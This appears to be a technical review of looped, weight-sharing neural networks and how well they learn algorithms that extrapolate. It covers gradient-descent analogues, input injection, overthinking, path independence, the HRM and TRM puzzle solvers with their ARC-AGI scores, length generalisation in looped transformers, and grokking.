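Being able to vary the steps also has benefits. If the largest value of s is κ times the smallest, the number of steps that gradient descent needs with a fixed step size grows in proportion to κ. An untied network can vary the step size on a schedule known as Chebyshev iteration, so that the number grows only with √κ. A looped network with less restricted attention can need even fewer steps by using a form of Newton's method, for which the number grows with log κ.

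### The same task with ordinary transformers

*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested similar problems with full transformers based on GPT-2. The standard model had 12 layers of width 256 and 9.48 million parameters, while the looped model had one layer of the same width and 0.79 million parameters. On 20-dimensional linear regression with 40 examples, a looped model trained for 20 loops matched the standard model and came close to the exact least-squares solution.

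With 12 loops, the same effective depth as the standard model, the looped model performed worse, so it needed more computation to match it. In another comparison, one layer needed about 20 loops to match an eight-layer standard transformer. The looped model used fewer parameters, but each of its steps achieved less.

The models' internal states differed too. Yang and colleagues trained small networks to predict the least-squares solution from the hidden state after each step. The predictions improved steadily from loop to loop in the looped model, but in the standard model they peaked around layer 10 and then got worse. This fits with the looped model repeatedly improving one estimate, though it doesn't show that each loop performs a gradient step.

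The looped model also learned from fewer distinct prompts and did better when only a few entries of w were non-zero. Yang and colleagues suggest that the looped model is biased towards simpler solutions. Saunshi and colleagues report a related pattern in language models, where looping helps reasoning more than memorisation.

But the simpler solution did not always generalise better. The looped model handled inputs with a skewed covariance better than the standard model, but did worse when all inputs were three times larger than in training. Gradient descent with a fixed step size would have the same weakness, because tripling the inputs multiplies s by nine. If a = 1 and s = 1 in training, each step would then multiply the error by −8. Yang and colleagues conclude that their model did not find an algorithm that works for every input distribution.

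The two models differed in more than weight sharing. The looped model received the input again at every loop, and training scored its answers from the last 15 loops rather than only the final one. Scoring many loops directly rewards a model for reaching a good answer and keeping it. Some of the steady improvement may therefore come from the training method.

### When a loop settles on an answer

Gradient descent eventually reaches a fixed point, where another loop changes nothing. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) studies when looped networks have useful fixed points. These have to depend on the input and be stable, so that a small disturbance shrinks over the following loops.

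Input injection, which adds the input again on every loop, is crucial. If the update is h → h/2, starting from the input, less than a thousandth of the input remains after ten loops, and the state approaches zero whatever the problem was. If the update is h → h/2 + e, where e is the input, the state settles at 2e from any starting point, so the answer varies with the problem.

Labovich proves a more general version of this. Without input injection, the fixed points of a looped network are isolated for almost all settings of its weights, so the input can only determine which one the network reaches. With input injection, a stable fixed point can move smoothly as the input changes.

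A network with isolated fixed points could in principle still solve a puzzle such as Sudoku, which has a finite number of possible answers, by having one fixed point for each answer. Labovich's second argument is that the network would struggle to learn these fixed points. As the state converges, the effect of a small change in the input on the final state shrinks exponentially, so training gets almost no information about how the answer should depend on the input.

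Labovich tested single-layer looped transformers on chess, Sudoku and prefix sums, which are the running parities of a string of bits. For prefix sums, the networks were trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512-bit strings. No configuration without input injection got any of the long strings right, while the best ones with it solved the task almost perfectly. On the harder problems in all three tasks, the best model with input injection beat the best one without it.

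Input injection doesn't guarantee stability. Labovich found that rescaling the state after each loop (outer normalisation) made stable fixed points easier to reach. The best models with outer normalisation beat the best without it by 13 percentage points on Sudoku and 4.5 on chess. But a stable fixed point can be a wrong answer, and a network may never get close enough to the right answer to settle there, so Labovich treats these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for reliable extrapolation.

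### Refinement and numbered steps

Refining an answer until it is stable is different from following a procedure step by step. In refinement, the state holds a guess at the whole answer and each loop improves it, so stopping early gives a rough answer and running longer does no harm. After three steps, someone following the five cards has the exact arrangement for the first three instructions but has not yet used the others. Step 4 follows the same rule as step 3 but applies a different instruction.

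Sharing weights is compatible with both refinement and solving a problem a few parts at a time. The theorem of Gatmiry and colleagues supports a bias towards refinement, and Zhang and colleagues interpret it that way. However, in Zhang and colleagues' experiments on rearrangements, looped networks solved a few more positions in each loop, and how many they solved per loop was linked to the number of loops allowed in training.

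Reaching a fixed point doesn't show which kind of process a network has learned. A program that follows the cards can leave its state unchanged after the last instruction, and it then looks as stable as gradient descent. Labovich's theorem also doesn't show that a step-by-step procedure needs input injection, because a network that stops after a set number of loops can keep the remaining instructions in its hidden state and never has to reach a fixed point.

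### How much a shared block can hide

A network with fewer parameters can still have room to memorise answers instead of learning a rule. For example, a table of the parity of every string of up to 20 bits has about 2.1 million one-bit entries. A block of width 512 stores about 50 million bits, so the table would fit many times over, even if training can't use all that space efficiently.

The block can also do different things on different loops, because it receives a different state each time. If the state contains a counter, some parts of the block can switch on only at loop 2 and others only at loop 20. A block of 3.1 million parameters, divided equally among 24 loops, could give each loop about 131,000 parameters of its own. Universal Transformers receive the loop number directly, and the SUBLEQ machine of Giannou and colleagues also depends on the block acting differently on different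 loops.

Parameter count is a poor predictor of which solutions training tends to produce. Very large networks often generalise well, even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training data. A common explanation is that simple functions correspond to a larger share of the possible weight settings, so training is more likely to find one. *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, an online discussion of learned search, includes a version of this argument.

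On this view, any bias towards a repeated rule depends on how many weight settings produce one, compared with the alternatives. In the multiplication example, an untied network can use any weights whose product is 8, so repeated doubling is one of infinitely many solutions. For the looped network, doubling is the only solution. In real networks, many weight settings compute the same function, and nobody has measured these proportions for the tasks discussed here. The argument makes a bias towards repeated rules plausible but doesn't establish how strong it is.

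### Search as a compact procedure

A preference for short descriptions might favour one kind of repeated procedure, a search through possible actions or plans for one that scores well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls learned algorithms that do this mesa-optimisers. It argues that pressure towards simplicity favours them because a search procedure can be much shorter than a list of all the decisions it produces. It lists weight sharing among the architectural constraints that can create such pressure.

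Their example is a network that has to find its way through one long maze. It could store every turn, but a general program for solving mazes may be shorter. Suppose the maze has a million junctions and the route takes 200 left-or-right choices. With made-up but plausible program lengths, the options compare as follows:

| Program | Length in bits | Running time | Length + log₂ time |
|---|---|---|---|
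| Try every sequence of turns | 100 | up to 2²⁰⁰ steps | 300 |
| Explore, marking visited junctions | 150 | about 2²⁰ steps | 170 |
| Store the route | 200 | 200 steps | about 208 |

The blind search scores best if only length counts. The more careful search scores best under Levin's measure, which also penalises running time, and the stored route would score best if time were penalised more heavily. Hubinger and colleagues similarly expect that penalising description length favours learned search, while penalising running time disfavours it.

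Their argument also requires a task varied or complicated enough that stored decisions take more space than a search procedure. Training must also be able to reach the search procedure through small improvements, which is difficult if most of the procedure must be in place before it helps at all. Looping removes part of this obstacle because training has to find the repeated step only once. Hubinger and colleagues offer these as theoretical considerations and say it is less clear how strongly realistic training methods select for search.

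The objection in *inner search processes are not compute efficient* is that search wastes computation wherever a task has regularities to exploit. On that account, simplicity would lead networks to search only in settings such as randomly generated mazes, which have few shortcuts. The number of loops also sets a hard limit on how far a network can search. A network that explores outwards by one junction per loop would get only 24 junctions from the start in 24 loops, so it could not find a route with 200 choices.

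The regression networks of Gatmiry and colleagues are arguably a small example of learned optimisation, since each loop adjusts an estimate to reduce an error on the examples in the prompt. But their design was so restricted that they could learn almost nothing else, so they are weak evidence that simplicity pressure would produce search in a less restricted network.

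## Recurrent networks trained on easy problems and tested on harder ones

If sharing weights favours a repeated rule, a network trained on short problems should also solve longer ones. Researchers first tested this on networks that repeat over the sequence, and later on networks that repeat over depth.

### Reading one symbol at a time

For *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, using strings of 1 to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. They scored each model by the percentage of output symbols it got right, averaged over the test lengths, and counted 90% or more as success. For each design, they report the best score from ten random starting points, because they wanted to know whether the design could learn the right algorithm at all.

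They sorted the tasks by the memory an ideal machine would need, following a hierarchy the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed in 1956. Regular tasks, such as parity, need only a fixed number of internal states. Context-free tasks, such as reversing a string, also need a stack, a pile with only its top item accessible. Context-sensitive tasks, such as writing a string out twice, need a tape on which the machine can reach every cell.

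The designs were a plain recurrent network, the same network with a stack or a tape attached, an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores) and a single-pass transformer. Guessing would score 50% on each task below.

| Task | Memory needed | Plain recurrent | With stack | With tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Fixed states | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
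| Reverse a string | Stack | 62.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 |
| Duplicate a string | Tape | 50.3 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 57.6 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50.3 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 55.5 | 54.3 |
| Binary multiplication | Tape | 50.0 | 52.7 | 58.5 | 53.1 | 52.2 |

The plain recurrent network solved all four regular tasks perfectly and none of the other eleven. Repeating one rule was evidently not enough without somewhere to store the results. The transformer solved only two tasks. One requires only comparing the first and last symbols, and the other is a sorting task in which the order of the input doesn't matter.

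Delétang and colleagues also examined how some of the successful networks worked. On parity, the hidden states of the plain recurrent network formed four clusters, one for each combination of the running parity and the last symbol read. Two states would have been enough, but the network otherwise followed the procedure a person would use, switching between even and odd. On string reversal, the network with a stack pushed each symbol onto it until the input ended, then removed them one by one. These networks therefore apply the same rule repeatedly in ordered steps, and an observer can decode the intermediate results.

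However, the comparison with the transformer doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights, because a recurrent network also automatically takes more steps on a longer string and needs no position codes. Delétang and colleagues suspect that position codes are the transformer's main problem. They tried five versions, including one without codes, but longer strings produce codes that were absent from training. The transformer's first-layer activations looked similar to those from training at length 50 but completely different at length 150.

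### The Neural GPU

*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), by Łukasz Kaiser and Ilya Sutskever, describes the Neural GPU. This network takes in the whole input at once and repeatedly applies the same update to all of it, for a number of steps set by the input's length. It learned binary addition and multiplication and handled numbers much longer than those it was trained on. An LSTM with attention couldn't even fit the training examples for long multiplication.

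This success depended heavily on the training run. Freivalds and Liepins (2017) say in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* that only a tiny fraction of trained Neural GPUs generalise well. With their changes, every model they trained could handle inputs 100 times longer than the training examples with less than 1% error, and learning binary multiplication took 800 training steps instead of 30,000. Both versions reuse their weights, so how well a model learns and generalises also depends heavily on other design choices.

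Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, found that a model with near-perfect accuracy on decimal multiplication of up to 100 digits could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. Randomly chosen long numbers almost never begin with many zeros, so an average over random tests would miss the failure. Anyone who knows long multiplication would find the padded version tedious but easy, so the model had evidently not learned the general rule.

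### More loops for harder problems

Harder problems are not always longer, so it is useful to choose the number of steps separately from the size of the input. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) does this with convolutional networks, in which each layer updates every position from the positions around it. The looped networks repeat one block of four layers. The untied networks are the same during training except that each block has its own weights, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than the one between recurrent networks and transformers.

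They chose three tasks:

- Prefix sums, the running parities of a bit string. Training used 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and the tests used 40 and 44 bits.
- Mazes, where the network marks the shortest path. Training used 50,000 mazes of 9×9 squares, and the test used 13×13.
- Chess puzzles from the website Lichess, where the network picks the best move. Training used 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385, and the test used harder ones.

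An answer counts as correct only if all of it is right. At equal effective depth, sharing weights gave the looped networks an advantage over untied networks, though often a small one. On 40-bit strings, the looped networks solved 25% of cases with 40 layers and 35% with 48, while the untied networks solved 22% and 23%. On the larger mazes, with 44 layers, the looped networks solved 30% and the untied networks 23%.

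Most of the improvement came from running more loops at test time. On prefix sums, the extra loops raised the looped networks' accuracy above 90% on the longer strings. Maze networks trained with 20 loops solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% when run for five more loops. The gains on chess were modest.

Information has to travel further in a longer string, and each extra layer extends the distance it can travel. To check whether this explained the improvement, Schwarzschild and colleagues included an untied network of 68 layers, which can carry information as far along the string as a looped network can in 16 loops. It still did badly. Training on 32-bit strings does not teach such a network to combine bits 40 places apart, while a looped network can reuse what it learned about combining nearby bits.

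The network's answers after each loop also look procedural. In an example with 40 bits, the network settled the answer from the start of the string to the end, finishing on its eleventh loop. That is about four bits per loop, or one for each layer in the block. Schwarzschild and colleagues compare this to a simple program that works through the string in order. In a maze, the network first marked two routes from one endpoint, then gradually became more confident about one of them and had the right path by the seventh loop.

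Two loops later, a few squares of that correct path had flipped to the wrong value. Schwarzschild and colleagues observe that people who have solved a maze don't get it wrong because they have time left over. Their test procedure partly hid this problem, because it took the answer from the loop where the network was most confident.

### Overthinking and two remedies

In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), Bansal, Emam and colleagues call this problem *overthinking*, meaning that accuracy falls when a network runs for more loops than it needs. Overthinking limited the earlier networks to problems only slightly larger than those in training, and Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent it.

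The first is input injection, which they call recall and compare to rereading the question. It prevents errors that build up in the hidden state from erasing the problem.

The second is a new training objective, the progressive loss. The network runs for a random number of loops, and training ignores how it reached the resulting state. The network then runs for another random number of loops, and training adjusts the weights so that these later loops lead to the right answer. With a maximum of 30 loops, for example, the network might run for 12 and then learn from the next 9. Because training can start from any point, a block that did something special on loop 5 would do badly, so the network has to learn an update that improves an unfinished answer at any stage.

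Here are the percentages of problems solved, each at the number of loops that worked best. Training again used 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes.

| Network | 48-bit strings | 512-bit strings | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, as deep as 30 loops | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 |
| Looped | 94.6 | 0 | 85.6 | 0 |
| Looped, progressive loss | 97.7 | 11.3 | 86.1 | 0 |
| Looped, input injection | 99.97 | 96.2 | 99.9 | 82.7 |
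| Looped, both | 99.96 | 97.1 | 99.9 | 97.3 |

The networks succeeded on the largest problems only with input injection, which also stopped accuracy from collapsing on smaller problems as the loops continued. The progressive loss mattered less for prefix sums, where it cut the loops needed for the best result on 512 bits from 466 to 237. On large mazes, adding it to input injection raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points.

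The untied network's score of zero on 512-bit strings is little evidence of what it learned. It has about 124 layers, and if each layer can move information only one place along the string, the last bit of the answer can't depend on the first bit of the input. The untied network is deep enough for 48-bit strings, and it solved 27.2% of those cases. The looped network trained with the progressive loss solved 97.7% at 27 loops, its best setting, and used fewer layers than the untied network, so extra computation can't explain the gap.

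But the progressive loss might explain part of the difference between the looped and untied networks, since the untied network had no equivalent. Without that loss, the looped network needed 42 loops to reach its best score. Bansal and colleagues also excluded networks that failed to fit the training data, which removed 6 of the 20 trained on prefix sums with the progressive loss but no input injection. Excluding them makes sense for studying what successfully trained networks learn, but it makes training look more reliable than it was.

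With both changes, the networks solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201 squares, after training on mazes no larger than 9×9. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel. Bansal and colleagues also show an 801×801 maze that the network solved by applying the equivalent of about 100,000 layers.

They briefly tried penalising errors more heavily at later loops to discourage long run times. Networks trained this way solved 72% of the 512-bit strings and none of the 59×59 mazes, though they did well on 33×33 mazes. In these preliminary tests, pressure to finish quickly made the learned procedure less general.

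Results were weaker on chess. On puzzles slightly harder than those in training, the untied network solved 61%, the plain looped network 79% and the one with both changes 83%. But the untied network was also worse on new puzzles of the same difficulty as those in training, so extrapolation doesn't explain the whole gap. On much harder puzzles, accuracy appeared to reach a ceiling. A hard chess puzzle may require an idea that the easy ones never used, whereas a large maze takes more of the same work as a small one. Schwarzschild and colleagues also warn that a difficulty rating based on people's results may be a poor measure of how much computation a puzzle needs.

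### Replacing the working state

Bansal and colleagues then changed the networks' hidden states during runs. After a network with input injection had solved a maze, they replaced its state with zeros, and it solved the maze again. They also gave a network working on maze A the state it had reached after 50 loops on maze B. Networks with input injection recovered and solved maze A in 97% to 100% of cases. Networks without it solved none, since the state was their only record of the problem.

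On prefix sums, they changed one bit of the input after the network had finished, and the network corrected its answer. The correction took longer when the changed bit was nearer the start of the string, where it affects more of the output. Recovery time fell linearly with the bit's distance from the start, as it would if the correction moved along the string at a steady pace.

Anil, Pokle and colleagues give a general account of this behaviour in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (2022). They call a computation *path independent* if it ends up behaving the same way wherever it starts. Repeating x → (x + 1)/2 always leads towards 1, for example, whereas the result of repeating x → x + 1 depends on the starting value and the number of steps. If a network's computation is path independent, extra loops can bring it closer to its answer without later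 moving it past that answer.

Their measure, the Asymptotic Alignment score, works much like the swap between mazes. They run a network on problems A and B until it reaches a final state for each. They then run it on A again, starting from B's final state, and on B again, starting from A's. The score is the average cosine similarity between a problem's two final states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

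On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, while one with a score of 0.32 was 87% accurate. On 64-bit prefix sums, a network with a score of 0.99 was 100% accurate, while one with a score of 0.62 was 67% accurate. When Anil and colleagues searched for starting states that would make the networks give wrong answers, accuracy fell to zero for the two low-scoring networks and stayed at 100% for the two high-scoring ones.

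Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and training method, the path-independence score correlated strongly with accuracy on a mixture of familiar and harder problems, as long as the networks ran for enough loops. To test whether path independence improves accuracy, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 of the prefix-sum networks. Starting the networks from random noise on half of the training examples, or varying the number of loops, raised both the score and the accuracy. Directly penalising path independence lowered both. A causal link is therefore likely, although noise during training could also help in ways unrelated to path independence.

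Some networks trained with random starting states applied only five layers during training and did poorly at that depth, even on problems of the training size, but reached perfect accuracy when they ran for many more loops. A stored set of answers wouldn't improve with more loops. A network can also be accurate without its state settling at a stable fixed point, the kind Labovich studied. Anil and colleagues found a maze network that ended in a repeating cycle of states and still had an accuracy above 99.9%.

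A path-independent network can still work in an orderly way along a string. Suppose that, at every loop, it updates all positions at once by

$$y_i \leftarrow y_{i-1} \oplus x_i$$

where $x_i$ is an input bit, $y_i$ is the current guess at the parity so far, and $y_0 = 0$. For the string 1011, starting from the guess 0000, the successive guesses are 1011, 1110, 1100 and finally 1101, which is correct. After t loops the first t bits are right whatever the original guess was, and once all of them are right nothing changes. This rule would account for the order in which the bits settle, the recovery times after a changed input and the network's indifference to its starting state. None of these three studies traced the rule in the weights, though, so it is only a plausible description of what the networks learned.

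It also differs from what a person does. Someone who loses the running total halfway through a sum usually has to start over, and someone handed the wrong arrangement of the five cards will finish with the wrong arrangement. The network described by this rule recovers automatically because each loop compares every part of its guess with the problem.

### Two small puzzle solvers

Two models from 2025 combine input injection with a training method much like the progressive loss. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, HRM, which has 27 million parameters and learns each task from about 1,000 examples, with no prior training on text and no written reasoning. It has two transformer modules of four layers each. The low-level module updates its state several times, then the high-level module updates its state once. Wang and colleagues based this design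 on brain regions that work at different speeds, and argue that each high-level update prevents the low-level module from settling too early.

An outer loop runs these modules for up to 16 passes, each starting from the state the previous pass reached. Training scores the answer after every pass and adjusts the weights without tracing the error back through earlier passes, a method known as deep supervision. Each pass applies 24 layers, so the effective depth is up to 384 layers.

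Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM's design in *Less is More* (2025). Her Tiny Recursive Model, TRM, uses one two-layer network for both roles. It keeps a current answer and a separate working state. It updates the working state six times using the problem and the current answer, then revises the answer. It runs this cycle three times per pass, for up to 16 passes, as in HRM. She points out that HRM's high-level state is its current answer, which the output layer can decode at any stage, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of hierarchy. The working state doesn't decode into a solution in the same way.

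| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55% | 75% | 40% | 5% |
| TRM | 5–7 million | 87% | 85% | 45% | 8% |

Sudoku-Extreme contains puzzles for which a good solving program has to abandon a guess 22 times on average. Maze-Hard asks for the shortest path through a 30×30 maze, and the path is always longer than 110 steps. A conventional transformer with eight layers and as many parameters as HRM couldn't solve the Sudokus after training on 1,000 examples, and solved only 16.9% of them after training on 3.8 million. HRM's computation is far deeper than that transformer's, so the comparison isn't evidence that sharing weights helps.

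Other comparisons on Sudoku come closer. When Jolicoeur-Martineau gave TRM separate networks for its two roles, which doubled the parameters, accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 84.1% accuracy for TRM with shared weights and 69.8% for a control without shared weights. Ge and Liao (2026), in *Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, report that a version of HRM with one shared block in each module and only 7 million parameters does at least as well as the original.

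All three results favour sharing weights, but they don't show that sharing helps by encouraging a repeated rule. Sharing also makes a network smaller, and a smaller network is less able to overfit 1,000 puzzles. TRM's accuracy fell to 79.5% with four layers instead of two, even though it still reused its weights and its effective depth was slightly greater.

The training method mattered at least as much. Training TRM on the errors of a full round of updates, instead of only the last step, raised its Sudoku accuracy from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing attention with a simpler way of mixing information between squares also helped greatly on the fixed 9×9 grid, though Ge and Liao say attention remains useful for the larger mazes. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) combines several methods to raise HRM's accuracy from 54.5% to 96.9%.

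These scores are also a different kind of evidence from the maze and parity results. The test Sudokus come from the same collection as the training ones, and the mazes are all the same size, so a high score shows that a model can solve new puzzles of a familiar difficulty but does not show length generalisation or depth extrapolation. However, Wang and colleagues found that an HRM trained with at most 8 passes solved more Sudokus when it could use 16, which suggests that passes beyond the number used in training still help.

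Researchers disagree about what HRM does as it repeats its steps. Wang and colleagues decoded its answers after successive steps on Sudoku and thought the sequence resembled a search that follows one possibility and backtracks at dead ends. Ge and Liao looked at the same intermediate answers, saw rule violations gradually disappear, and concluded that the model refines its answer instead of guessing and checking. The decoded answers alone can't settle the disagreement, because a changed entry could be either an abandoned guess or a corrected error.

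### Where the ARC scores came from

The ARC-AGI benchmarks should be a better test of general reasoning, because every task has a different hidden rule. A solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids and must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. It then has two attempts to apply the same change to a new grid.

However, before HRM is tested on the evaluation tasks, it trains on their example pairs, though not on the answers to the test grids. Each task also has its own learned token, which identifies the puzzle to the network. Wang and colleagues add rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of every task to the training data. At test time, HRM produces an answer for each of 1,000 such variants of each test grid, and the two most common answers become its two attempts.

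ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on hidden tasks and removed its parts one at a time in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). According to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of that work, HRM scored 32% on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

HRM's two-module architecture made little difference. Jolicoeur-Martineau cites ARC Prize's accuracy figures of 35.7% for a regular transformer and 39.0% for HRM. The transformer still ran inside the outer loop, so this result casts doubt on the importance of the hierarchy but not on that of repetition. The outer loop with deep supervision mattered much more, raising accuracy from 19% to 39%. ARC Prize found that the benefit came largely from using the loop during training.

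The model needed altered copies of the tasks in training, but about 300 per task were enough. Using such copies at test time helped only a little, as did training on other tasks. ARC Prize concluded that most of the performance came from memorising solutions to the tasks in the evaluation. In effect, training on each new task's examples teaches the model much of what a general reasoner would have to work out after seeing them.

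TRM depends on its task tokens in the same way. Its public ARC-AGI-1 model gets every task wrong if the token is blank or random. Extra computation also barely improved HRM's results on ARC-AGI. Wang and colleagues say this is because most of the tasks need only a few transformations. The results on Sudoku and mazes show that a small block, applied hundreds of times, can learn a reusable procedure for one kind of problem from about 1,000 examples. But researchers train a separate model for each kind, and these experiments don't show that a model can apply its procedure to a kind it wasn't trained on.

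The ARC scores attracted attention in 2025 because they beat those of much larger language models. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) lists the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.3% on ARC-AGI-2. That comparison is now out of date. ARC Prize reports that the winner of its 2025 competition scored 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2, three times TRM's 8%.

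## Looped transformers on longer inputs and longer chains of inference

The networks that solved large mazes and long prefix sums were convolutional, so each layer combined only neighbouring positions. Attention can read from any position, so a transformer also has to learn which positions to read from. A rule such as "read from five positions back" can work at every training length and then fail on a longer input.

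### Shared weights without a way to wait

*The Neural Data Router* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) studied this problem with a task called compositional table lookup. The task has eight symbols and nine randomly generated functions, each of which turns every symbol into another and never gives two symbols the same result. For the input "101 d a b", the correct output is the result of applying d to the symbol 101, then a, then b. A second version reverses the input to "b a d 101". Training used chains of up to five functions, and the test used nine or ten.

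All the transformers compared share one set of weights across their layers, like the Universal Transformer. Here are the percentages of correct answers on the longer chains, where guessing would score 12.5%.

| Network | Forward order | Backward order |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-weight transformer | 13 | 12 |
| With relative position codes | 23 | 13 |
| With relative position codes and a copy gate | 99 | 19 |
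| With geometric attention | 16 | 15 |
| With geometric attention and a copy gate | 100 | 100 |

Relative position codes describe how far apart two positions are, instead of where each one is. The copy gate lets a position keep its state during a loop. It combines the old state h with the layer's proposed new state u to give gu + (1 − g)h. The network computes g, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each entry of the state. The gates start almost closed, with g near 0, so a function at the end of the chain can stay unchanged until its input is ready.

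Geometric attention favours the nearest position that matches the query. If the chances of a match are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 from nearest to furthest, the attention weights are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Extra symbols beyond a likely match therefore hardly affect the result.

In the network with both additions, the gates opened one after another as each function's input became available, which is close to what a person would do with nine lookup tables. For networks trained on nested arithmetic up to five operations deep and tested at depths of seven and eight, the same additions raised accuracy from 47% to 98%. On nested lists of operations such as "maximum" and "median", the additions raised accuracy from 74% to 99%. In that task, the network worked on independent branches at the same time.

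The network also needed enough loops to solve longer chains. With eight layers it solved every chain of training length but only about 23% of the longer ones. With ten layers it solved 75% of the longer ones in forward order, and with twelve it solved all of them. Csordás and colleagues had predicted that it would need about twelve layers: one for each of ten functions, and two for organising the input and reading out the answer.

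Sharing weights therefore gave no useful extrapolation on this task until the network also had a gate to hold information back and attention that could find the right neighbour. The experiment doesn't show whether sharing was necessary, because it didn't include a transformer without shared weights that had the same gate and attention.

### One loop per symbol

Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, changed the training instead. They started from RASP-L, a small programming language whose programs correspond to operations that an ordinary transformer can learn easily and run in a single pass. RASP-L has no loops and allows only very limited arithmetic on positions. No known RASP-L program adds numbers, finds parity or copies strings with repeated symbols by predicting one token at a time.

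However, each of these tasks can be solved by repeating one RASP-L program, with the number of repetitions depending on the input length n. To copy a string, the program shifts it one place to the right n times. To find parity, it also shifts the string and updates a running answer as each bit arrives.

Fan and colleagues match the number of loops to the input's length during training, so a 7-bit string gets 7 loops and a 12-bit string gets 12. The training loss depends only on the final answer, which the network gives all at once. Because the same block has to finish after 7 loops on one string and after 12 on another, training favours a step that works at any point in the series of loops. Fan and colleagues also add the original input back in at each loop (input injection) and use no position codes.

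For binary addition, their hand-written program repeats the following step. It adds each column while ignoring carries, writes the carries down separately, moves them one place to the left relative to the rest, and treats the two results as a new pair of numbers to add. For 1 + 7:

| | Column sums | Carries | In ordinary numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0001 | 0111 | 1 + 7 |
| Loop 1 | 0110 | 0010 | 6 + 2 |
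| Loop 2 | 0100 | 0100 | 4 + 4 |
| Loop 3 | 0000 | 1000 | 0 + 8 |
| Loop 4 | 1000 | 0000 | 8 + 0 |

The two entries at the start are the numbers to add. The total stays at 8 throughout, and no carries remain after at most n + 1 loops. Every step has a clear meaning, but the program handles all the columns at once, while a person would normally finish the rightmost column before starting the next.

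The looped networks were trained on inputs of up to about 20 symbols. They were nearly perfect at parity on strings of more than 40 bits. On copying and addition, they were almost perfect on inputs ten symbols longer than any in training, where standard transformers failed. The standard transformers had 20 times as many layers as the looped block, so they were as deep as the looped network on its longest training inputs.

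The networks probably did not learn the hand-written programs exactly. In the programs for copying and addition, an extra step moves the finished answer one place too far, yet the trained networks kept the correct answer for some loops after reaching it. In the parity program, extra steps leave the answer unchanged, but the trained network's answer did not settle. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) lists as an open question whether successful extrapolation in looped transformers implies faithful iterative computation.

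### Who chooses the number of loops

For their main results, Fan and colleagues supply the number of loops both in training and at test time. This helps a lot, because a network set to run 30 loops on a 30-bit string already has the problem divided into the right number of steps and only has to learn what to do in each.

The experimenters also tried using the network's confidence to choose the number of loops. They ran the network for many loops and picked the loop at which it gave its own answer the highest probability. This worked well when they chose a single loop for all test problems of the same length. Choosing separately for each problem worked almost as well on tasks where the network settles on an answer, such as addition, but less well on parity. In every case, the training data still included the correct number of loops.

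Their other comparisons suggest that matching the number of loops to the input length matters more than sharing weights. On addition, copying and multiplication, a standard transformer that repeated a shared block 20 times, whatever the length, did better than one without shared weights but worse than the network with matched loops. A network that gave its whole answer at once after a fixed number of loops also generally did worse than one with a variable number.

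One control, the deep untied network that gave its whole answer at once, was worse at addition even on inputs of training length. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training such a deep model. The network's failure on longer inputs is therefore weak evidence about which rule an untied network would tend to learn if it trained well.

### Combining facts for the first time

A longer string gives a network more symbols to process, whereas a chain of facts requires it to look up one fact in its weights, use the result to look up another, and so on. To find the birth year of Barack's wife, for example, the network has to retrieve "Michelle" and then "1964".

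Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained ordinary eight-layer transformers on such questions about an invented world with 2,000 entities, linked by 40,000 single facts through 200 kinds of relation. Training included all of these facts, but only 95% of them appeared in two-step questions. The test used new combinations of facts from that 95%, and combinations of facts from the other 5%, which had appeared in training only on their own.

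The models fitted the training data after about 14,000 updates, but at that point they got at most 9% of the new combinations of familiar facts right. After about 50 times as many updates, they got nearly all of them right. This kind of jump, long after a network has fitted its training data, is called *grokking*. But on the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after two million updates.

An untied network can thus find a compact general rule without a loop. In the setting with 7.2 two-step facts for every familiar single fact, memorising everything takes about 314,000 entries. A network that looks up one fact in its lower layers and the next in its upper layers needs at most two copies of the single facts, or 80,000 entries. Wang and colleagues argue that training gradually moves the network towards this more compact solution. Consistent with this, a higher ratio of two-step to single facts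 made the jump come sooner.

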